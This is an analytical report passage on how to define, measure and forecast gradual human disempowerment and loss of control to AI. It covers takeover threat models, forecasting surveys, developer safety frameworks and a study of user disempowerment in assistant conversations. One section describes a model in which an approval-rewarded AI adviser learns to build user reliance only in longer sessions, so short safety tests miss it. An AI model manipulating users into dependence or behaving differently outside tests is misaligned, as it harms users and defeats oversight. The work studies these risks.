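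Bales defines domination as illegitimate power over people, where having power over someone means being able to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. He borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players but doesn't disempower them, because he exercises it with their consent and for their good. Incapacitation concerns daily life, including food, shelter, friendships and meaningful work, while disenfranchisement concerns the direction of civilisation.

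In the country with the automated government, people may be comfortable and have plenty of friends, so they haven't suffered incapacitation. They are close to disenfranchisement, at least within their own borders. It is harder to say whether anything dominates them, because that depends on whether unused power over people counts as domination. Some philosophers think it does. On their view, a slave whose kind master never gives orders is still a slave. Bales thinks AI systems would plausibly dominate people in this sense once they were capable and numerous enough, controlled crucial military and economic systems, and had used that control to gain wealth and political power, so he focuses on the open question of whether they would exercise such power. A resolution criterion that counted unused power could date the loss many years before anyone felt an effect.

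Bales also wouldn't call it disenfranchisement if AI systems changed what people believe and want, and people then steered civilisation accordingly, though he thinks this raises similar issues. This exclusion matters a good deal for gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and his colleagues expect AI-made culture to do something like this. A forecaster using Bales's definition would have to leave those futures out, even if few of people's original preferences survived.

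### Whose influence

Disenfranchisement concerns the whole species. Bales writes that it rules out human influence through democratic consultation, a dictator's whims, or any other process in which humans play a central part. So humanity would not be disenfranchised if a single dictator still directed civilisation, even if no one else had a say. That fits Davidson's view of concentrated power better than Duvenaud's concern with whether a state still has reason to serve its citizens.

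A criterion about most people would suit Duvenaud better, but most people already have very little influence over the course of civilisation, and a medieval peasant had less. If the catastrophe is that the typical person can't affect where civilisation is going, the clairvoyant might say that it happened before computers existed. The criterion could instead require a fall from present levels, or be based on what people can do together. A single voter almost never decides an election, but voters as a group can remove a government, and the catastrophe would end that kind of influence.

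*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Ze Shen Chin and three co-authors, deals with this by defining control relative to somebody, as their ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and winning a lottery isn't control, because nobody can do it reliably. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them later. They also need a working way to sense what is happening, decide what to do and act, enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and parts that don't work against each other. The paper leaves the meanings of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context, so the clairvoyant would need someone to define both.

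When they apply this to humanity, they find no central authority, no explicit objectives and no control process that anybody designed. Humanity's goals emerge from what billions of people and countless institutions do. They give one good example of humanity acting as though it were in control. Scientists noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and did so, and the layer began to recover. Their example of the opposite is war. Humanity's control is therefore patchy to begin with, and a forecaster who wants to say it has been lost needs some account of how much there was. Some writers argue that humanity never had control and so can't lose it. The ozone case is a fair answer to them, though one success doesn't show how much control humanity usually has.

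Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without AI gaining it, because AI disrupts whatever they were relying on. The clairvoyant can check for a takeover or a coup by looking for whoever now holds power, but in an uncontrolled outcome she would find nobody, so the criterion has to describe what humans can no longer do. It might ask, for example, whether any group of governments had within the past 20 years noticed a worldwide problem, agreed on a remedy and carried it out. She could nearly answer that question as worded, but it would give a false alarm if no such problem had come up.

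### How long the loss must last

An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, so a resolution criterion has to cover both the influence people have now and their chances of regaining control.

The payments company Klarna, which Chin and his co-authors discuss, is a small example. Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, and it sharply slowed its hiring. Service then got much worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff. Klarna had lost control of the quality of its service, but it could still notice this and change course. If every competent agent had retired and no one had trained replacements, the same drop in quality would have been much harder to reverse, but someone measuring only service quality could not have told the two situations apart.

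Sienicki and Sienicki keep the present state of influence apart from the prospects for recovery. Take some process F, such as the handover of government to AI, and let E be the permanent loss of meaningful human agency. They define

Q = P(not E | F)

which is the probability that people keep their influence or eventually regain it, given that the process has begun. The probability of permanent loss is then 1 − Q. An occupied country may have very little influence over its own affairs and good prospects of liberation, so its agency score is low and its Q is high. A country that has automated its army and closed the schools that trained officers may still be running its own affairs while its Q is low. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither a low score nor a low Q shows that a permanent loss has occurred. Nor does a failure to recover by some particular date, unless there is a reason why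 recovery would stay out of reach.

Permanence is hard to put into a criterion that passes the clairvoyance test, which requires that someone who knows everything that will happen could tell whether the event occurred. "People could not have recovered" is a claim about what would have happened if they had tried, so if nobody ever tries, knowing the actual future doesn't settle it. The usual solution is to replace the claim with something observable, such as human influence falling below a threshold and staying there for 100 years. But this criterion also counts a society that could have taken back control and never wanted to, as well as one that recovered in the 101st year. It also means nobody could score the forecasts for a century.

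People could plausibly regain their influence even after AI systems have gained power over them. Bales describes a range of abilities within which AI systems would gain most from controlling humans. Weaker systems couldn't do so, and stronger ones would have little use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance. A system might therefore disempower people for a while as it improved and then leave them alone, particularly if its goals were limited in scope. Bales presents this as one of several possibilities, and notes that AI far beyond human ability could endanger people simply by transforming the world. A criterion requiring ten years of lost influence would count the temporary case as a catastrophe, but one requiring permanent loss wouldn't.

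Other people want an earlier date. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that for people who plan their careers around how soon dangerous AI might arrive, the date that matters is the point of no return. He defines this as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. It may come years before AI systems hold any power.

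Two of Kokotajlo's three scenarios could lead to an uncontrolled outcome. In one, fairly narrow AI systems spread through the economy and speed up progress until safety research can't keep pace, while economic and political pressure prevents a change of course. In the other, AI persuasion tools split the public into entrenched factions that no longer take the danger seriously. In both, people would still be running everything on the day they lost the influence to prevent the outcome. The third scenario is closer to a takeover, with a dangerous superhuman AI nearly ready for use, no way to make it safe, and other developers about to copy it. Kokotajlo also allows that influence might be lost gradually over several years, a process that may have already begun, in which case any single date would be an approximation.

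Someone else could date the catastrophe in Ana and Ben's series by the point of no return. Suppose the last realistic chance to stop the decline passes in 2033, when humans still make 78% of decisions. The date would then be 2033, seven years before Ana's and 17 years before Ben's. This date is the most useful for anyone who hopes to prevent the catastrophe, but it is also the hardest to check, since it depends entirely on whether efforts after 2033 would have failed.

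### Whether the loss has to be bad

A loss of influence is an existential catastrophe only if it harms humanity's potential, so someone has to judge whether the loss is bad. Bales mostly leaves this question aside, but observes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from people losing democratic control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki say an assessor must judge which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count before calling a loss of agency existential.

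The clairvoyant could describe some futures in complete detail and still not know whether they were catastrophes. In one such future, people are healthy, rich and free to live as they please, while AI systems decide everything that affects the course of civilisation. The AI systems know what people value and serve those values better than any human government has.

A future in which AI systems give people what they want, but people can't influence those systems, is hard to classify. One reason not to call it a catastrophe is that influence was only ever a means to getting what people want, and plenty of people are happy to let a good doctor decide. One reason to call it a catastrophe is the risk. If the AI systems changed, or had misunderstood something important, nobody could correct them, and people would be like patients who can't change doctors. Some people would object even if there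 were no risk, because they think self-government is part of humanity's potential. These two objections lead to different forecasts. Someone concerned only with the risk should count this future as a catastrophe narrowly avoided if it goes well, while someone who values self-government should count it as a catastrophe either way.

Some people would welcome the loss. Chin and his co-authors report that ideas in favour of letting AI succeed humanity have been gaining ground, and that some supporters explicitly oppose any human suffering along the way. In a footnote, Bales raises an odder case, in which AI systems carry out a human plan after humans are gone. He grants that humanity would then, in a sense, still be directing civilisation. By that reasoning, humanity might keep some influence even after extinction, which is a good reason not to use influence as the only measure of a catastrophe.

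A forecaster can keep the value judgement separate by giving two probabilities. She might say there is a 20% chance that humanity permanently loses its influence, and a 50% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe if it happened. Her probability for the catastrophe is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Another forecaster might also give the loss a 20% chance but regard it as always catastrophic, which makes his final figure 20%. They disagree about ethics, but if they published only their final figures, readers would think they disagreed about AI.

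### What researchers have measured

Trying to measure a vague concept can make it more exact, and researchers have started to do this for individuals. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. The four authors included Duvenaud and two people at Anthropic.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when that isn't what she values. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest but, short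 of time, let an AI write her a public comment that doesn't express her view.

Transcripts seldom reveal what somebody values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. In a severe case, the AI might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user might hand over decisions across many parts of life. A small AI model removed irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, though that is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

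Severe cases were rare. The AI risked seriously distorting a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It risked seriously distorting users' value judgements or actions less often, though each risk appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some of those who acted against their values sent messages the AI had written for them and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues think the true figures are higher, because a user who regrets something later may never return to tell the AI.

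About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use. At 100 million conversations a day, even the small rate for severe reality distortion would mean about 76,000 cases daily.

To look for a trend, the researchers used a different sample of over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, all of which users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual disempowerment rose in the summer and fell towards the end of the period. A shift towards riskier subjects doesn't fully explain the rise, since the rates also went up within those subjects. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. For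 example, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people may complain about them, and emotional conversations would make up more of the sample. The rise is therefore weak evidence about users in general.

Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs up to conversations that had the potential to disempower them. They also gave above-average ratings when they had actually come to believe something false, and gave poor ratings mainly when they had acted on the AI's words and regretted it. So in the future where everyone is content, their contentment would be poor evidence that their values are being served if the AI can also affect what they believe.

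The study counts the loss of a skill as disempowerment only if the skill is needed to see the world accurately or act on one's values. Someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered by this definition. Lost skills still matter a great deal to whether disempowerment is permanent, because recovery would partly depend on how well people manage without AI. Chin et al. describe an experiment that measured this ability by giving some people an AI assistant for fraction problems, then removing it without warning. Those people solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. However, a few minutes of fraction problems is weak evidence about whether people could run a country without AI.

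### A formal index of lost power

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, takes a mathematical approach to an AI that can only give advice, which seems safe because people are free to ignore it. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't reconstruct the route by herself. Her goals haven't changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

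Oberman writes ε for the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each exchange it changes as follows:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it up, which is high for flattering messages, for example. With invented values of 0.05 for δ and 0.1 for η, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10% of the time after one exchange, 18.5% after two and about 54% after ten. Her reliance then levels off at two-thirds, where it fades as fast as it builds.

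He measures a person's power by what she can guarantee herself through her own choices, whatever the adviser says. He proves that more reliance never increases this guarantee and may reduce it, provided that the adviser is able to recommend anything she could have done unaided. His index of disempowerment is a subtraction:

disempowerment = what she could have attained with no adviser − what she can now expect

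Both terms use her original preferences. If she could have attained 100 by herself and can now expect 85, the index is 15. A benevolent adviser lowers the index, to −10 if its advice is good enough to bring her 110. Her guarantee may still have shrunk, because she would be worse off if the adviser turned against her. In the dispute about whether a loss has to be bad, the index therefore suits those who care only about results, and the guarantee suits those who object to depending on another's goodwill.

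Oberman then asks what an adviser would do if its reward depended on the user's approval in each exchange. In short sessions it does best by simply answering, but in longer ones it does better by first spending some effort on making the user reliant. In his worked example, the best policy builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. A safety test with short sessions could therefore miss the behaviour. Capping the adviser's influence from outside limits how much of the guarantee the user can lose, and resetting its memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure restores what the user has already lost through the adviser's steering.

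These theorems are about a simplified person who either obeys the advice or does what she would have done anyway. A real driver might infer from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and choose her own way round it. The simplified person's preferences also stay fixed, which excludes the cultural influence that worries Kulveit. The index compares her with what she could originally do alone, but the fractions experiment suggests that unassisted ability declines with disuse. Using the index on real people would require estimating ε from their behaviour, which means knowing what they would have done without the advice.

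### Delegation and lost control

A company that uses AI could publish figures much more like the statistical office's series. Suppose an AI developer reports the share of its research projects that AI leads, and that share rises from 5% to 30% in six months. Consequential work would be passing from people to AI in an industry that matters a lot to the future.

The figure would measure delegation, however, and not whether the staff could reject the results or take the work back. Two laboratories could both report 30%, or even 100%, and still differ in this respect. In the first, researchers understand what the AI has done, overrule it fairly often, and could do without it, though they would progress more slowly. In the second, nobody can follow the code any more, reviewers approve whatever they receive, and the managers believe that they would go bankrupt if they stopped using the AI. Sienicki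 and Sienicki would see delegation in both laboratories but a threat to human agency only in the second.

A measure of lost control would need to record what happens when people try to intervene. It could track how often staff overrule the AI and whether the change lasts, how long a team would need to take over a project, and what the company would lose by stopping. Measuring delegation would still be useful, because people have to delegate before they can lose control that way.

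### From individuals to civilisation

Sharma and colleagues suggest how individual disempowerment could add up to something larger. They expect teams of people and AI to compete with people working alone before AI systems compete with people directly. If the teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important economic and cultural work will drift away from those values. The study doesn't test this, since it covers consumers' conversations. The highest rates of potential disempowerment were in conversations about relationships, which have little to do with which companies win.

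The definitions also have a gap. They allow for people to be empowered in very restricted circumstances, since even a prisoner can understand his situation and act from his own values. They treat whether the world turns out as anyone would like as a separate question. Every person on Earth could therefore score perfectly while humanity had no influence. They would know that the automated economy ran regardless of what they wanted, sincerely object, and act on their objections without effect. The worried board members in Critch's story are already partly in this position. Conversely, a society whose citizens believe a lot of nonsense may still have working courts and elections.

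Individual distortions matter more to a whole society when they point the same way. If AI systems mislead 2% of voters, half towards one party and half towards the other, the errors roughly cancel. If all 2% switch from one party to the other, the gap between the parties moves by 4 percentage points, which is enough to decide many elections. Chin and his co-authors worry about errors in the same direction because so many people and companies rely on similar models. They cite an estimate that in late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for businesses' access to large language models. Mistakes by many human decision-makers tend to be scattered, but a few similar models may make the same mistake everywhere. To estimate the effect on civilisation from measurements of individuals, researchers would need to know how strongly the errors are correlated as well as how common they are.

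Individual measures are also relevant to only some routes. If next year's studies found that severe distortion had become ten times as common, a forecaster would have some reason to raise her probability that people will lose influence through culture or politics, where it matters what they believe and want. She would have much less reason to change her estimate for the economic route, which needs only employers who find AI cheaper than people and could happen even if everyone involved saw exactly what was going on.

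## Which questions forecasters, developers and governments ask

Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe are answers to questions that the forecasters didn't write themselves. The organisers of a tournament or survey decide what counts as a catastrophe, and the participants estimate how likely it is. If the organisers don't ask about a catastrophe that leaves no one in control, the participants give no figure for one, however likely they think it is. Organisers tend to choose questions whose answers they can score or somebody can use to make a decision.

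### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting tournaments commonly use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a single yes-or-no question, it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecaster's probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Maya gives an event a 10% chance and Omar gives it 40%. If it doesn't happen, Maya scores 0.01 and Omar 0.16. If it does, Maya scores 0.81 and Omar 0.36.

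The Brier score also rewards honesty. If Maya believes the probability is 10% and says so, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. If she says 40% to attract attention, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.16, or 0.18, which is twice as bad.

Nobody can calculate a score without knowing o, which records whether the event happened. Suppose the event is "humanity loses its influence by 2045", and in 2046 half the judges think it has happened. Maya's score is then 0.81 or 0.01, depending on which judge she gets. Scoring therefore gives forecasters no reason to be careful or honest on a question that fails the clairvoyance test.

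Scoring can't be the whole explanation, though, because organisers often ask about human extinction. If humans go extinct, nobody will be around to work out the scores, so a forecaster who cares only about her score should say 0%. Organisers probably ask anyway because people can agree in advance on what extinction means.

### Deaths and dates

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions). The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. They asked for the probability of each by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

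Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has a question on whether humans will go extinct before 2100 from any cause. Another series of questions there covers whether the population will fall by at least 10% within five years and, if so, whether AI will be the main cause. The Forecasting Research Institute returned to the 10% threshold in the spring of 2026. It asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least that share of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report on a Bloomberg article.

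Extinction questions exclude even some very violent catastrophes. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many different places and don't all depend equally on modern infrastructure, so a process that destroyed the world's institutions wouldn't cause extinction unless something also killed the survivors. They also distinguish extinction from losing the ability to reproduce. If the last children were born in 2095, humanity would be doomed, but a question about extinction by 2100 would still resolve as no.

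The table applies three kinds of question to four invented futures. The first three are uncontrolled outcomes, and in the fourth people keep their influence.

| Future | 10% die within five years, before 2100 | Extinction before 2100 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no date |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stay rich but have lost all influence by 2070 | No | No | Yes, if the respondent thinks it is severe enough |
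| Population falls by 1% a year from 2080, and the last people die in the 2200s | No | No | Yes |
| Automated companies use up the oxygen, and everyone dies in 2090 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A war between AI-equipped armies kills 2 billion people in 2040, and the survivors recover | Yes | No | No |

The first two kinds of question include an uncontrolled outcome only if it kills people quickly enough and before the deadline. Even then, its probability is part of the same total as that of an AI takeover. The third kind includes all three uncontrolled outcomes but doesn't separate them from takeovers or power grabs.

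Experts can rate competition as a risk without separately estimating the probability of a catastrophe that leaves no one in control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey that runs for several rounds, in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. They put competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power among the five likely to cause the most severe harm within five years. They also judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual.

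Here, though, the examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina alone did that much financial damage in 2005, while a slow loss of human influence might do none, since the automated companies in Critch's story make people richer for years. The experts could therefore be very worried about competition without saying anything about a permanent loss of human control.

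### Extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts has come closer to asking about lost influence. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ* on the method. In 2022 it asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* also gives a second version of the question, in which the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 AI Impacts added a third version, which limited the first to the next 100 years.

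The word "or" makes the answers hard to interpret. One researcher might answer 10% because she thinks AI could kill everyone, and another because he thinks people could live comfortably without any say in the future. A third might think that comfortable future is just as likely but answer 1%, because he doesn't consider it as severe as extinction.

Comparing the first two versions also doesn't isolate outcomes that leave no one in control. The first includes a coup by people whose AI works exactly as they want, and the second seems to exclude such a coup. But a respondent could count both an AI takeover and gradual disempowerment as an inability to control AI.

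The answers were also inconsistent in 2022. The median was 5% when the question was about AI advances in general and 10% when it was about inability to control AI, even though the second is one way the first could lead to such outcomes. Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the wording probably had some effect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the version.

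The gap was much larger in the 2023 questions about automation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to explain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys. A question about uncontrolled outcomes would need several wordings, because a single figure might depend mostly on how the organisers had described those outcomes.

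AI Impacts published its latest survey of researchers in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to the Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the general question still combined extinction with similarly lasting and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean rose much less, to 18.3% from the 16.2% given in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Neither increase shows whether researchers became more worried about extinction, disempowerment or both.

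AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received responses from about 10% of them, and analysed answers from 1,580 people. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal where AI Impacts found people to invite.

The survey also lists scenarios for the next 30 years and asks how much concern each one deserves. In the latest edition, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and around 70% thought the same about growing inequality. The 2023 list also included automation leaving most people economically powerless, which is close to part of gradual disempowerment. These answers can't be converted into probabilities, because someone might be extremely concerned about an outcome that is likely and fairly bad,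 or one that is unlikely and terrible.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined AI Impacts' invitation to take its survey. He told *Scientific American*, in "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", that many of the questions were written from an existential-risk perspective. The objection would apply even more to a detailed question about disempowerment, because describing an unfamiliar disaster step by step can make it seem more likely. An organiser could reduce this problem by describing, in equal detail, ways people might keep their influence.

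The combined question has spread. The organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted it for their audience. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts a very similar question, with a deadline of 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper defined humanity's downfall as extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future.

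*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models, when asked AI Impacts' question, gave a median answer of 10%. It warns that the models probably repeat what they learned from published surveys and other training data, so this isn't an independent estimate. Reusing a question lets organisers compare groups and years, which gives them a good reason not to split it. They could keep the comparison by asking the original question first and then asking respondents to divide their answer.

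### Questions that nobody can score yet

Reciprocal scoring is one way to reward careful forecasts without waiting for the event. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues proposed it in 2021, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it for distant events. An organiser divides forecasters into groups and asks each person to predict another group's median forecast. If that median is 6%, someone who predicted 5% scores better than someone who predicted 20%. The other group has the same incentive to think hard, so each person's best strategy should be to look for the most reasonable answer and expect others to find it too.

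When Karger and his colleagues tried reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could check, the forecasts were about as accurate as those scored in the ordinary way. That is encouraging, but people get a lot of practice at forecasting next month's prices or elections, and none at forecasting the permanent loss of human influence. If both groups say 2% when the evidence supports 20%, everyone gets an excellent score. If the question is vague, forecasters also have to guess how others interpret it. Still, organisers could use reciprocal scoring for an uncontrolled outcome today if they described it clearly enough.

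Another option is to let people's later opinions settle the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts what share of panelists will say in 2030 that AI progress most closely resembles a particular scenario. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this figure as an ordinary probability, and the institute corrected it after a reader complained, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

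Suppose an expert is certain that 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Her answer is 23%, even though she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose it. The institute could similarly ask whether most panelists in 2050 will say that humanity has lost its influence. That question would have a definite answer, but the panelists might be wrong. If AI had shaped their beliefs, as Kulveit fears, they might be least likely to report the loss in the futures where it was greatest.

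Conditional questions can help show why forecasters disagree. Two people may disagree about gradual disempowerment only because one expects AI to replace most workers by 2040 and the other doesn't expect it this century. An organiser could ask both to assume that it happens by 2040 and that nobody seizes power by 2060, and then ask how likely people are to have lost their influence. If their answers match, they disagree only about how soon AI will replace most workers. But somebody still has to define the loss of influence, and nobody can score the answers if either condition isn't met. A conditional forecast also doesn't show whether automation causes the loss. Countries that automate quickly might lose democratic control because their institutions were already weak.

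Forecasts of near-term indicators can be checked soonest. In its April 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes this measure. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. METR's results can settle such a forecast within months, but they measure what AI can do, not whether people can still overrule it.

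An indicator of lost influence would have to measure something like how often a government reverses an automated agency's decision. A forecaster's probabilities then have to fit together. Suppose she gives an uncontrolled catastrophe a 10% chance and thinks there is a 30% chance that such reversals become rare by 2030. If they do, she would raise her estimate to 20%. Her estimate if they don't, x, has to satisfy

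0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × x = 10%

so x is about 5.7%. If she says that she would stay at 10% in that case, she has made a mistake. Checking the indicator in 2030 would tell her which estimate to use, but it wouldn't tell anyone whether 20% had been the right number to move to.

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for useful indicators by having 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics work together to find out why they disagreed. It published the results of this adversarial collaboration in 2024. The median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, compared with 0.12% for the median sceptic. The best near-term question they found, whether evaluators would discover dangerous abilities in AI by 2030, accounted for only about 5% of this disagreement.

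Their definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and any outcome in which the human population stayed below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. A rich world in which people had no influence would not qualify. The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including extinction and large falls in human wellbeing. The median forecasts for this set were about 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

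So a deadline of 2100 and a narrow definition can hide a good deal of agreement. The larger figures aren't estimates for uncontrolled outcomes, however, since a takeover or a dictatorship could also reduce wellbeing, and people could lose their influence and still be happy. The organisers changed both the period and the outcomes, so we can't tell from the comparison which change made more difference.

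### What decision-makers can use

Economists often use the probability of extinction because it fits easily into their models. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much a benevolent planner would pay to reduce existential risk from AI, and find that the planner would pay a great deal even if the risk were low. A similar calculation for disempowerment would have to include how much worse life is for people who are rich but have no influence, which is much harder to agree on than the loss from everyone dying.

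Growiec and Prettner discuss how competition could make people hand over decisions. But they call the result an AI takeover, whether people give up their power voluntarily or AI takes it in pursuit of its own goals. They also expect one system to eventually dominate the others. A probability of takeover in their sense would therefore include much of what this report calls an uncontrolled outcome.

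*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups expert opinions in a similar way. Its "extinction doctrine" includes both a sudden hostile takeover and a gradual surrender of control as AI replaces people throughout society. This grouping works well enough for the paper's purpose, because both paths give governments a reason to doubt that they can keep superintelligent AI under control. A government deciding whether to spend money on securing AI systems or on protecting democratic institutions would need a separate probability for each path.

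AI developers mostly need to decide whether a model is safe to train or release. Their safety frameworks therefore set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards. Gradual disempowerment fits this approach poorly because it depends on how many people and institutions use AI, and for what. The same model might be harmless in a country where officials check its work and dangerous in one that has dismissed those officials. Many ordinary models could also together replace most workers without any one of them reaching a threshold.

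The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is unusually explicit about how it selects risks. A capability belongs in the main tracked categories only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Lost influence might well be irremediable, but as the previous section explained, nobody has a good measure of it. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a loss of influence that hurt nobody physically and increased economic output would probably not count as severe.

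Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came a little closer in September 2025, when the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers powerful models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The threshold is relevant to how people might lose influence through culture, but like the other thresholds, it wouldn't cover a diffuse loss of influence, such as when millions of people gradually come to prefer what ordinary models tell them.

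Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, April 2025) gives reasons for a similar choice. It divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A structural risk arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them wouldn't have prevented the harm. Competitive drift fits this definition almost exactly. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It leaves structural risks aside because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't create alone.

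That boundary is reasonable for a technical paper, because a company can decide not to release a model and can't make governments depend on their citizens. But two people from Anthropic worked on the study of Claude conversations described earlier, so developers can measure some of the relevant effects. A company could publish such measurements regularly even if it had set no threshold for stopping.

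Governments have taken a similar approach to regulating models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names loss of control as one of four risks that the most advanced developers must assess. Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In Critch's Production Web, people might still be able to do all three to any one company's model without regaining control of the economy.

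Independent experts write the International AI Safety Report with the backing of about 30 countries. Its first edition, in January 2025, distinguished active loss of control, where AI systems work against human control, from passive loss of control, where people stop exercising it. They might stop because they trust AI too much, because its decisions have become too complicated, or because competition pushes them to delegate. Passive loss of control is close to gradual disempowerment. The report found that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was, and it gave no probability of its own.

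The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes disagreement and gives no figure. It classes loss of control as a malfunction in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have little prospect of regaining it. A separate section on human autonomy covers people's growing reliance on AI and the possible decline in their critical thinking. This division suits officials who need to know which ministry or safety institute should deal with a problem. But gradual disempowerment begins with the problems covered under autonomy and could end in loss of control, and neither section gives a probability for the whole path.

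### Kulveit's explanation

Kulveit suspects that researchers also avoid the subject. His 2025 post *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* describes about a year and a half of conversations with people who had no trouble discussing other AI risks.

Kulveit describes a shell game in which people answer a concern about the economy, the state or culture by pointing to one of the others. When told that automation will weaken workers, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When told that the state will no longer need its citizens, they point to democratic institutions and cultural values. When told that culture may drift too, they suggest an economic or political solution. Kulveit found this especially common among people who worked on only one of the three areas.

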